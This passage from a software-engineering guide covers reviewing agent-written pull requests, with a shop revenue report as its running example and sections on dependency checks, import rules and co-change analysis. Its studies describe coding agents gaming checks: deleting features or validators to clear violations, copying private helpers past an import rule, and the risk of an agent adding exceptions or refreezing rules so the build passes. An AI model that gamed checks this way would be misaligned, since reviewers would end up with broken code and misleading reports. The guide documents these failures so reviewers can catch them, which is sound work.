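- dateutil, to step from month to month. pyproject.toml doesn't list it.
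  We have it only because pandas needs it.

New uses of other modules
- This change uses billing._net_amount to subtract refunds. It is private, and
  I haven't asked the billing developers about it.
- The report's tax table is a copy of checkout's, and nothing keeps the two
  the same.

The change relies on two assumptions about data and timing: order.total is in euros and includes tax, and settle-orders has finished before anyone opens the report. If settle-orders hasn't finished, the last day's orders are missing and the page shows no warning.

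The tests do not cover a month in which settle-orders ran late or failed, or a change of tax rate. They also use a mock instead of a real database.

Checked by hand
- I ran the report for August and compared ten orders with their invoices.
```

A reviewer would be right to send this change back, which is a good reason to write the note before asking for a review. The author can add dateutil to the manifest, but needs to talk to the billing developers about the private helper and should probably remove the tax table. The list of untested cases also gives the reviewer somewhere to start, which "all tests pass" does not.

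Few people search old pull requests, so the description is only a temporary record. Anything still on the list after the review should be moved before the merge to its permanent place, such as the manifest, the schema or the nightly job's configuration.

### How these records fail

Context files can go out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* tracked 44,732 paths that were correct when someone added them to a context file. In a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% of them became incorrect because the file or folder was gone. Developers or agents fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The rest were still wrong at the end of the study, a median of 59 days later. So teams tend to update the file along with the code or not at all. Review is the best time to check whether a change makes any line of the context file false.

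A program can check whether a path exists, but no similar check covers facts about things outside the repository. If the operations team replaces `settle-orders` with a different job, no commit touches the shop's code, so no reviewer has a chance to notice the outdated line. It helps to put a matching note beside the job, where the people who change it will be working.

Context files can also grow until the important lines are hard to find. The same study cites Chakrabarti, who found that they keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. It also cites a survey by Cai and colleagues, which found that developers mostly change their rules to correct an agent's errors, usually by adding another prohibition. This is a likely cause of the growth. Somebody should occasionally delete rules that no longer apply, which is much easier with a decision record that includes reasons.

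The pull request description has a different weakness, which is that the agent can fill it in. Willison warns that agents write convincing descriptions and that authors have to review these too. Suppose the agent fills in the form for the revenue report by comparing the manifest before and after the change. It finds no difference and writes "New packages: none". This is true of the manifest, but the code still imports dateutil. The form then makes things slightly worse, because a reviewer who sees the question answered is less likely to check.

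People can also approve such answers without thinking about them. Van Heesch and colleagues call this "fly-by approval" and say that people start to consent by habit when agents ask for confirmation often enough, as they do with cookie banners. This is their interpretation of the discussion, and they didn't measure it, but a form with twenty boxes on every pull request seems likely to have the same effect.

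A shorter form that requires specifics is harder to fill in carelessly. It can require every new import line, with its file and the manifest line that covers it, instead of a yes or no on whether there are new packages. For `dateutil`, an agent would have to leave the manifest column empty or invent an entry, and a reviewer can check either one in under a minute.

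## Checking packages and the environment

A program can match import lines against the manifest faster and more reliably than a reviewer with a form. This check matters most for the revenue report's use of dateutil. It works best with four others: installing the project on an empty machine, pinning versions, listing the packages that are installed only because other packages need them, and looking into any package new to the project.

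### Comparing imports with the manifest

The comparison is between the packages that the code imports, excluding Python's standard library and the project's own modules, and the packages listed in the manifest. If an imported package is missing from the manifest, somebody should declare it there. The project may not need a package that is listed in the manifest but never imported.

deptry, a free checker for Python, makes this comparison. For the revenue report, it would print something like this:

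```
reports/revenue.py:3:1: DEP003 'dateutil' imported but it is a
transitive dependency
```

A transitive dependency is a package that a project gets only through another package. Maven, a common build tool for Java, has a command, `mvn dependency:analyze`, that compares the packages the code uses with those the manifest declares, and reports transitive dependencies that the code uses directly without declaring them. The comparison usually takes seconds, so a team can run it on every pull request and block the merge until the manifest is right.

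The fix is one line in `pyproject.toml`, but it must use the name `python-dateutil`, which is the package's name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. A simple comparison can give wrong results when import names and package names differ. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, put 112 Python questions to six models, all from 2024. They couldn't automatically match 4 of the 87 imported libraries to a package, mostly because the names differed. Specialists make this mistake too. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, removed 26 entries from an earlier list of packages that AI models had supposedly invented, because they were correct imports of real packages. A good checker gets the names from the installed packages or from a table of known differences.

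The comparison also misses packages that the code never names. Suppose the shop reads price lists with `pandas.read_excel`. For current Excel files, pandas normally needs openpyxl, which it doesn't install by default. The shop's code never imports openpyxl, so the checker doesn't report it as missing. If somebody declares it, the checker will probably report it as unused, and the team will have to record an exception. Checking imports between the project's own modules, such as the import of `_net_amount`, requires architecture rules instead.

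### Installing on an empty machine

To test the manifest, the team starts a machine with only an operating system and Python, installs what the manifest lists, and runs the program and its tests. Many teams already run their tests on a fresh machine, but they may speed this up with a prepared image or a cache of installed packages. Either can contain packages that the manifest doesn't list.

This check would find the missing openpyxl, as long as a test reads an Excel file. It can also find missing software that doesn't come from Python's registry. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) asked agents to build small programs for clean machines. Claude Code's first attempt failed for 32 of 50 C++ programs, 28 of them because the agent had assumed a system library was installed. Claude Code fixed all 28 after seeing the error message, so this check can save a reviewer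 a lot of work.

But an empty machine doesn't reveal the problem with dateutil if the manifest lists pandas. Vangala and Malik show that installing pandas also installs python-dateutil, numpy, pytz, tzdata and six.

Suppose an engineer removes pandas from the manifest and runs `pip uninstall pandas`. This command leaves pandas' dependencies in place, so dateutil stays on the engineer's machine and the report still works there. On a newly built server, the report stops with `No module named 'dateutil'`.

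| Check | While the manifest lists pandas | After an engineer removes pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Report's tests on the developer's machine | Pass | Pass, because dateutil is still there |
| Report's tests on an empty machine | Pass | Fail, unless a test tool installs dateutil |
| Comparison of imports with the manifest | Reports dateutil | Reports dateutil |

The team can avoid the exception in the table's second row by installing only the packages for the live service, starting the program and loading every page. They can then add the test tools and run the tests.

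A similar failure can happen without anyone removing pandas. Version 3.0 of pandas no longer requires pytz, a time zone library, so code that imported pytz without declaring it could break after an ordinary upgrade.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex 0.52.0 and Google's agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every prompt asked for a complete list of dependencies. They tested the resulting 300 new projects, written in Python, JavaScript and Java, on a clean machine, and 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. Undeclared packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, while bugs in the code caused 50.

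The paper's text gives the share of projects with a missing declaration as 13%, but its tables show 13 projects out of 300, which is 4.3%. The tables seem more reliable because they break the count down by agent and language, though they don't fully match the paper's other counts. Eleven of the 13 projects were in Python, about 9% of the Python projects.

The results for Gemini are the most relevant to the revenue report. All 40 of its Python projects ran on the clean machine, although four did not declare a package they used. Those packages must have been optional or installed by another package, as dateutil is. In one machine-learning project from the study, the code imported numpy but the manifest listed only scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, all of which install numpy.

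### Pinning versions

A manifest often allows a range of versions, such as `python-dateutil>=2.9`, and the lock file pins the exact version of every installed package. Pinning makes the other checks repeatable, though it finds no problems by itself. Without pinning, a clean setup next month could install different versions from today's.

A lock file can also mislead a reviewer who searches it for dateutil, which appears there with an exact version only because pandas needs it.

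A pinned version is not necessarily a good choice. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 Python questions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of the libraries when asked to write it in a comment beside each import, but for only 6% when asked for a `requirements.txt` file, where a version would be more useful.

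Depending on the model, the median version in the comments was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. In 37% to 56% of the tasks, at least one version had a publicly known vulnerability. Many versions didn't install on Python 3.12, partly because older packages rely on a module that was removed in that release.

These vulnerability rates are probably higher than in everyday work because Wang and colleagues sampled only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. When a model gave no version, they substituted the newest release as of February 2026 and counted its vulnerabilities. In the `requirements.txt` test, 22% of GPT-5.4's library versions were vulnerable, and most of these must have been newest releases that the model hadn't chosen. So leaving out the version doesn't reliably avoid vulnerabilities either.

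Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped. GPT-5.4's share of vulnerable versions in the comments fell from 40.5% to 38.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 38.6% to 46.6%. Giving the models a list of safer versions cut these shares to 10% and 12%.

The models in this study had no tools, whereas a coding agent can look up a version. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), agents gave a version constraint for 75.0% of the packages they added. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a team shouldn't let an agent write versions from memory. The team can use the context file to instruct the agent to use the package manager instead. For example, `uv add python-dateutil` finds a current compatible release and records it in the manifest and the lock file.

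### Packages that arrive through others

Package managers can also show why a package is on the machine. For the shop, `uv tree --invert --package python-dateutil` would print something like this:

```
python-dateutil v2.9.0.post0
└── pandas v2.3.3
    └── shop v1.0.0
```

Python-dateutil is installed only because pandas depends on it. This is useful to know before removing pandas, but it isn't a fault in itself. Python-dateutil depends on six, which the shop also has without declaring it. That is fine, because the shop's code never imports six and python-dateutil declares it. Only the comparison with the imports can distinguish the case of six from that of python-dateutil.

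Vangala and colleagues blur this difference in their main result. They report that a Python project declaring 3 packages typically loads 37, and they describe the gap as hidden complexity that agents fail to specify. Nearly all of the gap consists of indirect packages, which is normal. Their machine-learning project declared 3 packages and loaded 52, but the only missing declaration they identify is numpy. The size of the increase from declared to loaded packages is also uncertain, since the paper gives a factor of about 12 for Python in one place and 2.5 in another.

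Vangala and Malik measured this again in a follow-up study of 50 tasks in four languages. They compared the packages each agent declared, the packages the package manager installed, and the packages the program loaded when it ran. On average, the package manager installed 2.06 times as many packages as the agents declared in Python, 3.97 times as many in Java and 11.4 times as many in JavaScript. The prompt asked agents to list indirect packages too, which probably made the manifests longer and these ratios smaller.

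By this measure, agents declared both too few packages and too many. On average, the Python manifests left out 29% of the packages a program loaded. The most frequent omissions were `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, which are usually installed as dependencies of other packages. The 29% therefore doesn't measure how often agents failed to declare a package that their code imports directly, which is the kind of omission that matters for the revenue report. `python-dateutil` was missing from 23 manifests, but the study doesn't separate the programs that imported it directly from those that loaded it through pandas or another package.

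Only about 5% of the packages that agents declared for Python programs were unneeded, but JavaScript programs never loaded about 49% of the packages that agents had declared for them. Some of these may still be necessary, because the researchers traced only particular runs. A package for exporting PDFs would look unused if nobody exported a PDF during the run.

The newer study doesn't show whether agents have become better at declaring what they import. Vangala and Malik see no meaningful improvement in newer agents, but they don't give exact model versions for the products they name (Claude Code with an Opus model, Codex and Gemini Code Assist). The tasks and measures also differ from those of the 2025 study. All of Gemini's Python projects ran at the first attempt in the earlier study but only 32% did in the newer one, a drop that is hard to explain by a change in ability alone.

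In the newer study, the researchers also had Claude Code do the tasks three times from scratch, and it never declared the same set of packages all three times for any task. So if a reviewer rejects a change and the agent starts again, the package checks have to run again.

In both studies, agents created new projects, but most pull requests change existing ones. An undeclared import might be easier to miss in an existing project, because more packages are already installed.

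### Looking into a new package

The name of a new package could be wrong. Churilov collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist at the time, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. An attacker can register such a name and wait for people or agents to install the package, an attack known as slopsquatting. This still seems uncommon, since only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and not necessarily with bad intentions. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

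If a package name doesn't exist, the installation visibly fails. A name that exists but belongs to the wrong package is more dangerous. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own computer, a classifier flagged a package name as suspect 179 times. In half of these cases, the name existed on PyPI. One such name was `skimage`, the import name of a library whose package is called scikit-image. The classifier flagged these names because their registry entries looked suspicious, which doesn't prove that the packages are harmful. A reviewer should still follow the link from the library's official documentation to its registry page, rather than just check that the name is registered.

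A reviewer can judge whether a package is maintained by checking whether anyone responds to bug reports and whether the package works on current versions of the language. The date of the last release is less useful, because a small library that does one thing well may not need a release for years.

Tools such as `pip-audit` check installed versions against a public database of known vulnerabilities. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on 117,062 dependency changes in GitHub pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. However, 37% of those choices needed a major-version upgrade, which can break existing code, compared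 with 13% for people.

This comparison may not be entirely fair to agents, because Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups were doing similar tasks. Either way, the check is quick enough to run on every change. It should also run on a schedule, because researchers may disclose a vulnerability after the merge. It can't find vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, and it usually can't show whether the shop's code uses the vulnerable part of a package.

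The reviewer should also ask whether the code needs the package at all. Vangala and Malik picked out tasks that they thought the standard library could handle alone, and Claude Code still declared an outside package in about 92% of them. The revenue report uses dateutil only to step from one month to the next, and Python can find the first day of the next month without it:

```python
next_month = date(year + month // 12, month % 12 + 1, 1)
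```

With this line in place of the import, the report no longer needs dateutil, and removing pandas can't break it.

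## Checking the rules about which part may use which

To catch the revenue report's import of `_net_amount`, the team needs an architecture rule and a program that checks the code against it. Engineers call this conformance checking. Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan published a well-known version in 1995, long before coding agents existed.

### From import lines to violations

A conformance checker reads every source file and records which module imports which as a graph. Each module is a point, and each import is an arrow from the importing module to the one it uses. The shop's graph would include an arrow from `reports.revenue` to `billing`. The team writes down which arrows it allows, and the checker reports every arrow that breaks these rules, usually with a file and line number.

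A team can list either the dependencies it forbids or the only ones it permits. If it lists the forbidden ones, a new module can import almost anything until somebody thinks to add a rule. A list of permitted dependencies takes more work to maintain, but a new import fails the check until somebody allows it. The extra work seems worthwhile for a few sensitive modules, such as the one that handles payments.

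Import Linter, a free checker for Python, supports both. According to Import Linter's *Contract types*, a "forbidden" rule stops one set of modules from importing another, while a "protected" rule lets only listed modules import a given module directly. A "layers" rule arranges modules from top to bottom and lets each use only those below it.

For JavaScript and TypeScript, dependency-cruiser defines each rule as a pair of path patterns. Its sample rule stops code outside the test folder from importing code inside it. ArchUnit checks similar rules for Java, and teams normally run them with their unit tests. It can check individual methods as well as modules, and it can derive rules from a component diagram, so that the build fails when the code no longer matches the diagram.

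### A rule for the private helper

Import Linter's graph has modules in it but no functions. If billing is a single file, importing `_net_amount` creates the same arrow as importing a public function. The billing developers would therefore first move their private helpers into a separate file, `billing/internals.py`. Then the team can add this rule:

```
[importlinter]
root_packages =
  reports
  billing

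[importlinter:contract:billing-internals]
name = Use billing's public functions. If one is missing, ask for it.
type = forbidden
source_modules =
  reports
forbidden_modules =
  billing.internals
allow_indirect_imports = True
```

The last line is easy to forget. By default, the checker also follows indirect imports, as Import Linter's *Forbidden* page explains. Billing's public functions use the private helpers, so without that line the checker would reject even a report that used billing properly.

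The command `lint-imports` runs the check. For the agent's pull request, it would print something like this:

```
Use billing's public functions. If one is missing, ask for it. BROKEN

reports is not allowed to import billing.internals:
-   reports.revenue -> billing.internals (l.4)
```

If the developers don't want to move anything, they can use Pylint, a general checker for Python. Its optional `import-private-name` check reports imports of names that start with an underscore. This check is quicker to set up, but it can't enforce other structural rules, such as which of two modules may import the other.

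An agent can remove either error by copying the body of `_net_amount` into the report. The check passes because the import is gone, but the shop now has two versions of its refund arithmetic, just as it has two tax tables. This is why the rule's name includes what to do instead. A reviewer should still look at how the agent removed a violation, because a passing check doesn't show that.

### What an import graph leaves out

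The copied tax table adds no arrow to the graph, so the graph looks slightly tidier than it would if the report correctly called `checkout.tax_rate`. The report's dependency on the nightly job is also missing from the graph, because the report relies on a status in the database and imports nothing from the job.

The same goes for any two modules that depend on each other only through shared data, such as the `total` column. Configuration can also hide a dependency. Django, for example, loads parts of an application from a list of names in a settings file, so a checker that reads only import lines won't connect the settings to the code they load. If billing ran as a separate service, the report would call it over the network, and the graph would show that the report imports a library for web requests but not which service it calls.

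A team can cover part of this gap with a cruder check, which searches the source for the billing service's address or the name of the orders table and fails the build if either appears outside the one module that should contain it. This works only for text that is distinctive and written out in full.

Some rules are too general for a text search to check. For example, the instructions for agents in VS Code's repository forbid one component from changing another through the second component's storage keys, which are the names under which it saves settings. To enforce that rule, a checker would need information about which component owns each key.

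### Turning a context file into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses this VS Code rule to explain a tool that turns a context file into automated checks, so developers don't have to write each one by hand.

ContextCov first splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" might be under "Testing", which is under "Backend", so it shouldn't apply to the rest of the program. A language model rewrites each instruction as a sentence that makes sense alone, and then sorts it into one of four kinds:

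- Instructions about commands, such as "never use `npm run compile`". ContextCov puts a small script in front of the real command. When the agent runs the command, the script blocks it and prints the rule.
- Instructions about code patterns, such as a preferred way to write a function. A generated program searches the parsed source for violations.
- Instructions about structure that a program can test, such as which layer may import which. A generated program examines the import graph.
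- Instructions about structure that depend on intent, such as the rule about storage keys. Here a language model reads the change and gives its opinion, which appears only as a warning and doesn't block anything.

The tool saves the checks in a file that developers can read and edit before using them. If the shop ran its own context file through ContextCov, the result would probably look like this:

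| Line in the shop's context file | Likely check |
|---|---|
| List every imported package in `pyproject.toml` | A program compares the imports with the manifest |
| Import only names without a leading underscore | A program searches the parsed code |
| A nightly job sets the status "settled" | None, because this is a fact and not a rule |
| Get tax rates from checkout, don't copy them | A model gives a warning |

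Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 SWE-bench tasks from 12 Python projects. A language model wrote a context file for each project from its contributor guides and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, 93 of which relied on a model's judgement. When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they reported 5,435 possible violations. People examined a random sample of 384 and judged about 83% to be real violations.

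An agent running on GPT-5.2 then attempted the tasks. With the context file alone, 67.0% of its final patches had no violations. This rose to 88.3% when it also received ContextCov's error messages and could correct its work up to five times. All the remaining violations involved code patterns rather than commands or structure. The agent also fixed slightly more of the bugs, 57.3% compared with 53.0%.

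The compliance figures favour ContextCov, because Sharma measured compliance with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback. A more independent test would have people look for violations in the final patches. Sharma also reports that compliance dropped to 50.3% when a second language model reviewed the patches instead. That result is doubtful because the paper gives identical figures (151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations) for what should be two separate measurements of these patches, one by the checks and one by the reviewing model.

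### Whether agents repair what a checker finds

Teams will often leave an agent to repair a violation. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tests how well agents do this, but Wynter has a clear conflict of interest. Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which makes CodeAssure, the commercial checker in the study. Wynter also planted the defects that the checker had to find.

The study used 30 small pull requests to ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other 5 correct. A few defects were visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. Most broke a rule specific to the project. For example, one made a module in the data layer import a web route, and another added a command without the test that the project requires.

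Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on each pull request five times with each of three models. In one condition, it received only an instruction to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the other, it received CodeAssure's findings, which gave the location of each violation and a goal for the repair but no patch, and it could make a second attempt if violations remained. Wynter also tried giving the agent comments from GitHub's Copilot code review.

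The main measure was the share of runs in which every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there:

| Help for the agent | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| Copilot's review | 32% | 46% | not tested |
| CodeAssure's findings | 69% | 90% | 93% |

CodeAssure's findings helped all three models, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). The exact size of the gains is less certain because there were only 25 defective pull requests. Sonnet gained 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 26 to 64. Sonnet with the findings also did far better than Fable without them, and cost $0.17 per change instead of $0.91. These costs exclude any licence fee for the checker.

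The findings helped most when the code didn't reveal the rule. Before Wynter checked whether the repairs compiled, Fable without the findings had repaired 14 of the 15 runs with defects visible in the code, but only 13 of the 45 in which the change broke an architecture rule. With the findings, it repaired all 45.

An agent working alone has to discover a rule before it can notice a violation, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent the rule. Only four of the ten projects had a context file, and Wynter didn't test agents that had every rule in writing. Sharma's agents had the rules as text, and they still complied more often when they received error messages. A checker therefore probably adds something to a good context file, but less than Wynter's percentages suggest.

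The comparison with Copilot is also uneven. Copilot's comments made no significant difference to either model, but Copilot reviewed the changes with its default settings and no custom instructions, so it had no list of the projects' rules beyond what was in their repositories. The agent also had only one attempt to act on Copilot's comments. GitHub lets teams give Copilot their own rules, but Wynter didn't test that.

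Nine free tools, including Semgrep, SonarQube and Pylint, found 8 of the 31 defects between them. CodeAssure found all 31, 7 of them only partly. The free tools ran without any project-specific rules, whereas CodeAssure had each project's rules, including the kinds that Wynter deliberately broke. None of the nine was a dedicated conformance checker such as ArchUnit or Import Linter. The result is good evidence that installing a general checker doesn't enforce a project's own rules, but weak evidence that CodeAssure is better than a free tool with the same rules.

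The Rust compiler and its standard checker found 6 of those 8 defects. In three cases, a forbidden link between two packages created a circular dependency, so the build failed. A team that can express a boundary in its build settings may not need a separate checker for it.

### Repairs that delete the feature

Agents often removed a violation by deleting the new code that contained it. Working alone, Haiku removed a feature in 13 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Fable in 44. Wynter counted a feature as removed if the agent deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added, or reversed a renaming that was the point of the change. If Wynter had checked only whether the defects were gone, Fable working alone would have scored 80%.

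CodeAssure reports a deleted file as a separate problem. With this check, removals fell to 7 for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and none for Fable. When Wynter reran everything with only that check turned off, removals rose to 19, 29 and 17. So telling an agent exactly where a violation is doesn't stop it from deleting the feature.

The check looks at whole files and can miss smaller deletions. In two Python pull requests, part of a data schema imported code from the service layer, which the project's rules forbid. In 21 runs, agents kept the file but deleted the validator, the code that used the import and checked incoming data. This satisfied the rule, but the program no longer checked the data.

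The same could happen to the revenue report. An agent told to stop importing `_net_amount` could delete the line that subtracts refunds. `lint-imports` would then pass, and the report would count refunded orders as revenue. A test with a partly refunded order would catch this, so a reviewer should make sure there is one before sending the violation back to the agent.

Agents may also treat a checker's findings as complete. One pull request added a required parameter to a function, which broke four existing calls to it. CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four every time when it was given no findings. Wynter suggests telling the agent to look for related problems as well.

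That could encourage needless edits, however. On the five correct pull requests, agents working without CodeAssure changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, and Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of these. Agents using CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, left the code alone in all 75. But the CodeAssure agents were told to fix the reported findings, while the others were told to look for problems themselves.

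Wynter has published the outcome of every run, but the agents' logs and code changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement, which makes it harder for others to check the scoring. It would help if someone unconnected with the company repeated the study with a free conformance checker and the same written rules for every agent.

### Enforced layers at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI built these rules into its project from the beginning. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), by a member of the team, describes an internal product of about a million lines, all written by the company's agent, Codex. Three engineers started the project in August 2025, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. People don't have to review these pull requests, so the automated checks do work that a reviewer would do elsewhere.

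The team divides each business area into the same six layers, in the order Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Dependencies may run in only one direction through these layers. Functions that every area needs, such as logging in, come through a single interface called Providers. Codex wrote the programs that enforce these rules, and the build rejects any dependency that breaks them.

The error messages also contain repair instructions, so an agent that breaks a rule learns what to do instead, even if it missed the relevant line in a long document. The name of the shop's Import Linter rule does the same on a small scale. In ArchUnit, a developer can use `because` to attach a reason to a rule, and the reason becomes part of the rule's text.

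Lopopolo says that documentation alone didn't keep the code coherent. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into a check. Even with the layers, the code still got worse in some ways, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including poor ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Agents now regularly look for departures from a set of written principles and submit small corrections.

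Lopopolo doesn't report how often Codex broke the layer rules or how the project would have gone without them. He also writes that nobody yet knows how the structure of such a system holds up over years. *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), an outside commentary from the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also found little in the account about verifying that the product does what it should. An agent could follow the rules for all six layers and still write code that calculates revenue incorrectly.

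### Java projects after adopting agents

Whether other teams need such strict rules depends partly on how much agents damage a program's structure without them. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) looked for this damage in 151 open-source Java projects. Of these, 74 had adopted a coding agent, as shown by a context file or a credit to an agent in the project's history. The other 77 were similar projects with no detected adoption.

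They compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. They took monthly snapshots of each adopting project from six months before adoption to six months after, and of the similar projects in the same calendar months. A program called Arcan counted four kinds of architectural smell in each snapshot. Most were cyclic dependencies, in which parts of a program depend on each other in a circle.

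After adoption, the number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the other projects, which is well within chance (p = 0.82). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The amount of code grew by 12.8%, so the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam say this fall isn't an improvement, because the projects had as many smells as before and more code. The fall could look like an improvement if it were the only figure reported.

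Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that their findings don't support stricter architectural safeguards in the short term, but they suggest that teams track the raw number of smells and look again after a year or more. They contrast their result with *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, in which warnings from code checkers rose by 30% and complexity by 41%. One possible explanation for the difference, which they didn't test, is that agents write more complicated code inside modules but mostly respect the boundaries between them.

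The study covered established projects for only six months after adoption, and Arcan failed on some of the largest. More importantly for reviewers, the study didn't compare the code with any project's intended design, so its results can't show whether agents broke more project-specific rules. For example, the revenue report's import of `_net_amount` breaks the shop's rule, but it is a single arrow from one module to another. Arcan wouldn't count it as a cyclic dependency unless it completed a circle.

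### False alarms, outdated rules and exceptions

Some false alarms come from reading vague instructions strictly. ContextCov turns the instruction "Use pnpm" (a JavaScript package manager) into a ban on three competing tools throughout the project, although the developer may have meant only one folder. Sharma prefers this because developers can correct a rule that is too strict, while a missed violation stays in the code. That is reasonable if someone has time to correct the rules, but if a sixth of the reports are wrong and nobody does, people will probably start to ignore the reports. A team can run a new rule as a warning for a few weeks and let it block merges only once its reports are mostly right.

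A rule that was correct when it was written can also become outdated as the design changes. Suppose the shop lets reports import only billing, checkout and orders, and the accounts department then asks for a report on shipping costs. An agent that isn't allowed to import the shipping module might add a function to billing that just passes on the shipping cost. The check passes, but billing now depends on shipping for no good reason, which is a worse structure than if the report had broken the rule and imported shipping directly. Someone should have the authority to change a rule that no longer fits.

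ArchUnit's guide says that a new rule in an established project often finds hundreds or even thousands of violations. Böckeler compares adding such checks to an old program with "drowning in alerts". The usual solution is to record the existing violations and report only new ones, which ArchUnit calls freezing a rule. When somebody fixes an old violation, ArchUnit removes it from the record, so it will report the violation if it returns.

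Freezing lets a team start checking immediately, but it makes old violations easy to forget. GitLab keeps lists of old violations for its dependency-cruiser rules, and its documentation says no automated job reports the real total, so a developer has to run a separate command to see it. A monthly count would at least show whether the lists are getting shorter.

Broad exceptions can also hide new violations. ArchUnit can ignore every violation that mentions a certain class, including any that an agent adds later. Naming the exact import is safer. Import Linter does this with its `ignore_imports` list. By default, it reports an error when an entry no longer matches anything in the code, so the team has to delete exceptions it no longer needs.

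An agent can edit these lists too. ArchUnit's `freeze.refreeze=true` setting accepts all current violations, so the check passes. Apache's Flink project tells developers to try to rework their code first. If they still need an exception, they turn the setting on, run the tests once and turn it off again. An agent told to get the build passing could do the same without trying to rework anything. Wynter prevented this by making the rule files read-only for the agent. On GitHub, a team can use a `CODEOWNERS` file to require the billing developers' approval for any change to Import Linter's configuration. Otherwise, the agent could get the revenue report past the check by adding `reports.revenue -> billing.internals` to `ignore_imports`, and a reviewer who read only the Python files would miss it.

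## Finding code that has to change together

Import rules don't cover files that depend on each other without an import. When the shop sends its sales to the accountants, `exports/tax_codes.py` turns each country and tax rate into the tax code that their software uses, such as `DE19` for Germany at 19%. The export reads the rate from the order's record in the database, so it imports nothing from checkout. But if Germany raises its rate to 21% and somebody updates only checkout's tax table, the export has no tax code for orders at the new rate.

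Files may also have to agree on a name or a format. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies packages of scripts and written instructions that extend Claude Code. In one pull request, a developer replaced a model's name in a script and had to make the same edit in 24 instruction files. Dependencies like these seem to be common. A study of Apache projects by Oliva and colleagues, cited in *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026), found that 91% of the pairs of files that tended to change together had no static dependency, such as a function call.

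### Counting past commits

A project's history can reveal these pairs. Developers and agents save their work in commits, each of which is a set of changes made together. If the same commits keep changing two files, one file may depend on the other. This tendency is called co-change, and the usual measure of it is confidence:

confidence(A → B) = commits that changed both A and B ÷ commits that changed A

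One command counts every file that changed along with checkout's tax table:

```
git log --full-diff --format= --name-only -- checkout/tax_rates.py |
  sort | uniq -c | sort -rn

  20 checkout/tax_rates.py
  18 CHANGELOG.md
  17 exports/tax_codes.py
   4 checkout/cart.py
```

The tax table changed in 20 commits, and 17 of them also changed the export mapping, so the confidence from the table to the mapping is 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85. The confidence can be different in the other direction. If the mapping changed in 25 commits, the confidence from the mapping to the table is 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68, perhaps because the accountants sometimes rename a code when no rate has changed.

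Suppose an agent's pull request updates Germany's rate in checkout but leaves the mapping alone. The 0.85 is a reason to open the mapping and check whether it has a code for the new rate, but it doesn't mean there is an 85% chance of a mistake. The three commits that changed only the tax table are worth reading too. If two of them only corrected comments, and someone had to fix the mapping the day after the third, then every rate change has needed both files, and the reviewer should ask for the missing code. If the agent had only reformatted the table, the reviewer could approve the change as it is.

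Confidence is less reliable when it is based on only a few commits. Two files that changed together in 2 commits out of 2 have a confidence of 1.0, but that could easily be a coincidence.

### Files that change together by accident

The shop's changelog has a confidence of 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90, higher than the export mapping's. But if developers edit the changelog in 900 of the project's 1,000 commits, they would edit it 90% of the time whatever else they changed. A second measure, lift, corrects for this:

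lift(A → B) = confidence(A → B) ÷ share of all commits that changed B

For the changelog, lift is 0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1, which is what chance alone would give. The mapping changed in only 25 of the 1,000 commits, so its lift is 0.85 ÷ 0.025 = 34.

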